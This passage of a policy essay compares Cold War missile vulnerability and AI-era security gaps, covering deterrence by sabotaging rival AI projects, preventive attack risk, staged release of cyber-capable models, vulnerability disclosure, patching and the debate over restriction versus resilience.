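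A small yearly risk of a mistaken launch adds up over decades. If the warning system produced one serious false alarm a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 40 years would be 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 percent. The real chance per alarm is unknown, and crews have caught every error so far. Von Hippel cites two cases in which crews took eight minutes to cancel a false alarm instead of the required three, and lost their jobs for it.

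### Did the Soviet Union react?

Von Hippel argues that the MX and Trident II opened a real window of vulnerability for Soviet and Chinese missiles in silos, and that both countries responded by putting many of their missiles on mobile launchers. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 288 long-range missiles on trucks and 33 on trains, together about 23 percent of its ICBMs.

The dates weaken the claim that the Soviet Union built mobile missiles simply in reaction to the MX. Podvig reports that Soviet engineers had tried to build mobile ICBMs since the 1960s. Work on the truck-mounted missile that succeeded began in 1977, nine years before the first MX entered service, and work on the rail version began in 1979. Soviet planners may have been anticipating the MX, which was already in development, and more accurate American missiles gave them a reason to persist after several failures. But they had wanted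 missiles that could survive an attack before the MX existed.

Podvig concludes that "internal inertia" drove the Soviet program more than any effort to get ahead of the United States. Soviet leaders had already settled the rough size of their force, so if Podvig is right, the American buildup probably changed which weapons they built more than how many. American restraint would then have slowed the program less than a pure arms-race theory predicts.

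The American choices could still have done harm. Whatever led each side to build more accurate missiles, those missiles could have made a crisis more dangerous, because leaders who thought their silos were about to be hit would have had a strong reason to fire first.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some writers expect AI to create a similar fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The state's rivals may be at its mercy if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't, so rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

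Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning this motive into deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage might begin with secretly disrupting the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centers. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are already so easy to sabotage that MAIM describes the present situation, whether or not governments adopt it as policy.

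Deterrence of this kind needs a threshold for action, and AI has no obvious one. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but an AI company may improve its models every few months for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival could therefore act too early and attack an ordinary business, or act after the advantage it feared already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should announce in advance which steps would bring which response, but they list defining these thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution.

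The saboteur also has to find the project. A state might hide it or divide it among many sites, and copies of a finished model are much harder to destroy than the data center that trained it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and agreements to make data centers more open to inspection. Inspection would help most with large, known sites and least with secret projects, which rivals would fear most.

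Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. The victim might mistake a limited cyberattack for the beginning of a larger one, or feel it had to retaliate for a strike on its territory. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers built far from cities and prefer that states have options short of bombing. These measures would reduce deaths from a strike, but they might make leaders more willing to order one.

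The plan works only while each side's projects are vulnerable to attack, so it can create a window of its own. If a state starts moving its data centers underground, its rivals may decide to attack before the work is finished. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as the basis for stability, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

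### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

Analyses from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether rivals strike first depends heavily on what their leaders believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would push a state toward attacking a rival's program. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that experts who convince a government that AI will transform the balance of power may help it prepare, but may also give it a reason to attack.

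The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about where the danger lies. Fearon doubts that AI will let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such a complicated attack and the defender could use decoys or change its plans. He worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. If leaders accept his view, they have much less reason to strike a rival's AI program. But Karl Mueller argues that a state could attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible, much as Americans once feared Soviet missiles that weren't accurate enough to carry one out.

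Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, since rivals would spend less time guessing about each other. Miles Brundage draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and warns that companies and governments in a hurry will neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because rivals in a fast, secret race would still be uncertain about each other and would have less time to correct mistakes. Van Evera's cases show what can happen when leaders are both uncertain and short of time.

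This evidence doesn't give a reliable probability of an attack, because no state has fought a war over an AI program and the historical cases involve different weapons and much less destructive wars. Setting a rival back by only six months would usually not justify risking a nuclear war, but leaders would be more tempted to attack if they thought those six months would decide the contest permanently.

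Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more rewarding. Retaliation is a weak threat against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, but protection doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor protection over trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

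### Closing a gap without frightening a rival

A government that discovers a gap can often choose how to close it. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* examines how steps that make one state safer can make others less safe. The problem is milder when a rival can see that a measure is useful only for defense. The table shows whether a rival could see this for some measures from the missile and AI debates.

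| Measure | Does it reduce exposure? | Why a rival might worry |
|---|---|---|
| MX in old silos | Hardly | It can destroy the rival's silos |
| Trident II on submarines | Yes | It can survive an attack and also destroy silos |
| Soviet missiles on trucks | Yes | They are harder to count, but poorly suited to destroying silos |
| Launch on warning | Yes, if the warning is correct | A false alarm could start a war |
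| Fixing widely used software | Yes | Its spies may lose a way in |
| AI that finds software flaws | Yes, if someone fixes them | The owner may keep the flaws for attacks |

After a policy review in 2010, the United States decided to cut the warheads on each Minuteman missile from three to one. An attacker that aims two warheads at a silo now uses two to destroy one, so the missile is a less attractive target. With fewer warheads, the Minutemen also pose less of a threat to Russian silos. The change is reversible, which limits its power to reassure. Von Hippel reports that in 2024 a Senate committee asked for a plan to put the extra warheads back more quickly.

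Flaw-finding tools are harder to classify as offensive or defensive because the same search serves both purposes. Suppose a government's AI model finds a flaw in a program that both it and its rival use. The government can tell the software's maintainers, whose patch can protect both countries, or keep the flaw secret as a weapon, which leaves its own computers vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. An outsider who knows only that the government has bought a powerful model can't tell which it will do. A record of reporting flaws quickly would be some evidence that it will report new ones, though it could still be holding back its best discoveries.

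Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would agree on visible differences, such as special hardware or watermarks that others can check, and exclude firms that don't comply from valuable markets. This might work for a weapon that needs its own equipment. It would do less for a general model that can both repair and attack software, since the hardware would be the same for both uses.

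## How can the gap be shortened?

Defenders can shorten a window of vulnerability by starting work on a defense earlier, deploying it faster, or keeping the attack capability from hostile actors for longer. They can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. These measures can conflict, because a rule that keeps a powerful AI model from attackers may also keep it from the people who repair software.

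In the earlier example, the hospital scanners had a buffer of 6 months, a lead time of 18 months and a window of 12 months. A rule that delays the criminals by 2 months cuts the window to 10 months. A program that shortens the hospitals' lead time by a third, to 12 months, cuts it to 6 months. The table also shows a software company that has the same buffer but needs only 7 months to prepare.

| Measure | Software company's window | Hospitals' window |
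|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 12 months |
| Foresee the attack 4 months sooner and start at once | none | 8 months |
| Foresee the attack 4 months sooner but start no earlier | 1 month | 12 months |
| Delay attackers by 2 months | none | 10 months |
| Delay attackers and defenders by 2 months each | 1 month | 12 months |
| Cut lead time by a third | none | 6 months |
| Delay attackers by 2 months and cut lead time by a third | none | 4 months |

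The faster defense helps the hospitals more because it saves six months, while the rule gains only two. A month off the lead time is worth the same as a month added to the buffer, so the better choice depends on what each month costs. It also depends on the attacker. A spy agency with its own AI model doesn't wait for a public release, so only the faster defense would help against it.

### Foreseeing a capability sooner

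An early warning has to reach the people who can fix the problem and persuade them to start. Some of the best evidence comes from tests done before a model's public release. According to Anthropic's May 2026 progress update, *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Defenders could read this about three months before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out.

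Toner also values trials that measure uplift. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear forecast and concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. The later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant gain for novices, so she may have dated the start of the buffer too early. Preparing too early does little harm if the effort goes into measures such as respirators, which also protect against natural outbreaks.

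It is harder to foresee when a capability will spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, forecast that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, came out in August. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many developers and GLM-5.3 is only one model. But a supplier that had planned to finish its repairs by December would have been about three months late.

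Governments can get advance notice too. A June 2 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before developers give them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

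Thirty days may be enough for officials to test a model and warn agencies, but companies own most of the software at risk. If the government uses the full month and the developer doesn't postpone the public release, trusted partners have a month less to find and fix flaws in their software. Partners also have trouble planning. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration apparently finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. A company that makes hospital pumps can't easily tell whether it qualifies for early access or how early that access would be.

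### Delaying the spread

In a staged release, vetted defenders get a model before the public does. The launch page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. More than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Some had already used it for several weeks by the time of the announcement. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and health care, across more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way can protect many users at once, but a small utility benefits only if its suppliers are on the list.

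OpenAI divided access by type of work. CyberScoop describes three levels: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber for defensive work such as checking patches, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work under tighter controls. OpenAI's Daybreak program now has a Blue level for common defensive tasks and a Red level for more sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September.

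Even that number is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need the most advanced tools. Vetting them all would take a long time, and every approved user is another possible source of misuse or theft.

One way to shorten the gap is to share a model's results without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Some risk remains, because a dishonest customer might submit a copy of someone else's open-source program and use the list to attack it. OpenAI also works through security companies such as Cisco. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* presents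 this as a way for organizations to benefit without running their own AI security program.

These restrictions delay only attackers who would otherwise use the restricted model. Anthropic's restriction could have delayed criminals who would have misused Mythos Preview through an ordinary account, but only for about five months at most, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anthropic had no control over the timing of that release.

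The US government also delayed some models itself. On June 9 Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for wider use that blocks hacking work. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so any defenders using Mythos 5 lost it too. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, which is much less than the 87 days organizations typically take to patch a flaw that attackers are using.

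OpenAI then agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to making this "the long-term default". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Leaving that choice to companies is also a problem, because early access can give a security firm a commercial advantage over its competitors as well as serve the public.

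### What defenders did with early access

The clearest results come from organizations that own the code they repair. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the newer model, but the 271 flaws were still fixed. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, though Anthropic didn't say how many Cloudflare had fixed.

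Volunteer maintainers moved more slowly. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only finished patches, it will rise as maintainers finish the harder patches. Many of the reports were recent, so 14 percent understates what maintainers would eventually fix. By November maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws, counting those of every severity.

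Public records cover only part of the work of finding and fixing flaws. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic found about half a percent of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November, but that count excludes fixes that partners make quietly in their own products. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of those fixes.

### The disclosure problem

A warning helps defenders prepare and also tells attackers where to look. Suppose 100 hospitals use a scanner with a serious flaw. If the person who finds it tells nobody, there is a 20 percent chance that attackers will find it themselves, and all 100 hospitals will then be exposed. A public warning makes it almost certain that attackers will learn of the flaw, but gives hospitals a chance to protect themselves first. If 70 manage it in time, 30 are exposed. The expected number of exposed hospitals is 20 with silence and 30 with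 a warning, so silence is better. In this simple case, publishing helps only if:

share of targets still exposed when attacks begin < chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway

AI raises both sides of this inequality. It makes attackers more likely to find the flaw without help, which favors publishing a warning. But it also lets them build an attack sooner after the warning, while more hospitals are still exposed, which favors withholding it.

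The usual compromise is to tell the manufacturer first, as Anthropic does under its 90-day rule. Anthropic explains that if a patch arrives sooner, the industry convention is to publish the details about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies the company's disclosure policy to open-source software and to closed software it has permission to test. A private warning works best when few people need to know. If 50 suppliers share the flawed code and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. With 200 suppliers, it is 87 percent.

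Secrecy also makes a warning hard to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic's disclosure ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. Anthropic reveals the flaw's severity after it has told the maintainers, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends.

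A hash can show that Anthropic didn't rewrite a finding later, but it doesn't show that the finding is correct or help a hospital decide which machine to disconnect. Similarly, because the companies didn't disclose their cryptographic discoveries, organizations couldn't tell which systems to replace first.

A warning can recommend protective steps without identifying the flaw. In May Anthropic advised organizations to test and install patches faster, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed records of network activity. A second login check can stop an intruder with a stolen password, whatever flaw the intruder planned to use. Such advice gives attackers almost nothing new. But defenders have heard it for years, and a general warning may not persuade a busy hospital to act.

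### Deploying defenses faster

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures into avoidance, defense and remedy, according to the point at which they interrupt the harm. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training employees and letting only a few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal still steals information from a weapons maker and sells it to a foreign government, false documents planted among the real ones may remedy the harm by misleading the buyer.

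| Type of measure | Purpose | Examples for attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make harmful use harder or more costly | International cooperation on justice, better detection of intrusions |
| Defend | Make an attack less likely to succeed | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Reduce the harm after an attack succeeds | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation |

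Defenders can use AI to repair flaws. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing members use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it. OpenAI has published a design for a "Defense Factory", in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes. In OpenAI's design and Anthropic's scanning product, people still review the fixes. Review takes time, but it is needed because AI models often write incomplete patches for complicated flaws.

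Developers can also remove code that attackers could reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Removing an unneeded feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. But some users may depend on the feature, and the 493 suggestions only protect users once maintainers act on them.

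Maintainers need time more than they need additional reports. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't design patches fast enough. At Glasswing's launch, the company offered up to $100 million in credits for its models and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organizations. In August it added $35 million in credits, partly for groups that patch widely used projects. Cash made up about 3 percent of the $139 million total. Credits can pay for an AI model to draft a patch, but a volunteer with a full-time job may need a salary or a colleague's help to review it.

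Small utilities often have even less help. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support to organizations with limited security resources, and aimed for them to use it within six months. That would be about $20,000 for each of the nearly 49,500 American community water systems if they split it equally, but they will share it with banks, local governments and others. A utility can use this support to find and repair faults in its software, but not to buy a new pump controller.

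OpenAI had already offered states and utilities affected by the recent attacks on water systems up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. It reports that teams developed patches and confirmed fixes without interrupting water service, but it doesn't say how many systems they repaired. In its open letter, OpenAI recommends measuring progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. Those figures would be more informative about the $1 billion program than the amount spent.

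The June executive order could speed up the later steps. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order requires the Treasury Department and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. This could spare volunteers from handling several reports of the same flaw. The order also requires new directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems. A private hospital doesn't have to follow those directives, but it may benefit if they prompt a supplier it shares with federal agencies to act.

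A clearinghouse can distribute a patch only if someone writes one. When a manufacturer stops supporting a device, the owner eventually has to replace it, and replacing the most exposed devices first shortens the gap. A hospital with 500 unsupported devices that can replace 50 a year would need ten years to replace them all. If outsiders can reach only 80 of them, the hospital can replace those first, in about 19 months. Attackers who get in another way could still reach the other 420, so the hospital also needs to separate those from the rest of its network.

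### Limiting the damage

Where installing a patch would interrupt an essential service, OpenAI's open letter calls for compensating controls, which are other protections that make up for the missing patch. A hospital might disconnect a scanner from the internet and let it communicate only with the computer that stores its images. This makes the scanner harder to attack and hinders an intruder who takes it over from reaching the pharmacy's systems. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the measure is both a defense and a remedy. The drawback is that the manufacturer may no longer be able to service the scanner remotely.

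Backups help after an attacker has destroyed or locked an organization's data. At least one copy should be offline, because intruders may delete any copy they can reach over the network. Staff also need to practice restoring it, since a backup that takes three weeks to restore may be of little use to an emergency department. Backups don't help when attackers steal records and threaten to publish them.

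Manual operation can keep an essential service running until its computers work again. Workers at a water plant may be able to open valves and test the water by hand, and nurses can record medicines on paper. This requires enough trained people on each shift and equipment that still has manual controls. A utility can run a drill to check whether it has both and find out what to fix before an attack.

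These preparations can be as valuable as a much shorter window. Suppose attacks cost the hospitals in the earlier example $2 million a month during the 12-month window, or $24 million in total. Measures that halve the damage from each attack would save $12 million, as much as cutting the window to 6 months.

### Restriction or resilience?

Experts disagree about how much to rely on restricting AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues want lasting controls on chips, model files and the models' behavior. Their case is strongest where a single attack could kill a huge number of people and no adequate defense exists.

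The software company in the example doesn't need a lasting restriction because a two-month delay already closes its window. The hospitals would need criminals to be held off for 12 extra months, which would triple the buffer. That would be difficult when open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. A restriction might last longer in a field where skills or materials are harder to get, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability would still fall.

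Toner proposes delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time and using that time for large defensive projects. She suggests preparing infrastructure operators for AI attacks, building frontier models into widely used security tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. This approach suits the software company well, but the hospitals would still have a four-month window after a two-month delay and a one-third cut in lead time. Toner accepts that some buffers will be too short and that attacks could do enormous damage, especially if AI advances very quickly. She argues that adapting is a better bet than trying to contain a capability indefinitely.

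Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are wary of "extraordinary" government action, meaning action that anticipates harm before there is clear evidence of it, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June fits all three descriptions. Kapoor and Narayanan still think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

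Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been better than people at some of this work, and anyone can download one. Defenders adopted them widely, and software became safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders eventually caught up, but only after a damaging period much like those that early restrictions are meant to shorten.

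A company that can change its own software can build resilience quickly. The hospitals need resilience most, but it is hardest to organize there. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. If officials take a year to fund the hospitals' 18-month project, the lead time becomes 30 months. A restriction may need only one order from the executive branch. But a government that relies on restriction has nothing to fall back on if a cheaper training method suddenly puts the capability within everyone's reach.

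*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that restriction harms defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Attackers can already use open-weight models unmonitored and with the safeguards removed. Saxe, a security researcher, therefore wants AI companies to release their best closed models widely and monitor them for abuse. If defenders need those models to write their fixes, withholding them can lengthen the lead time by as much as the buffer and leave the window unchanged.

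This argument is strong for the software company, which can turn a better model into fixes within weeks, but weaker for the hospitals, where most of the 18 months may go to testing and installation. Saxe's own list of common weaknesses includes outdated software and missing login checks, which many organizations have left unfixed for reasons other than a lack of AI. He wrote on July 1, before GLM-5.3 came out and AI-assisted attacks increased. He expected attackers to avoid closed models because companies monitor them, but Britain's cybersecurity agency later found some attackers using illicitly resold access to them.

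Saxe would go further and have American companies release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he warns, servers in democratic countries may come to depend on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. He accepts that attackers would benefit too, but considers that dependence much more dangerous. If attackers turn out to gain more than defenders, a company can withdraw access to a monitored model but not an open-weight release. For the hospitals, an open-weight release that brings the attack forward by 2 months lengthens the window from 12 months to 14, unless it also helps them finish sooner.
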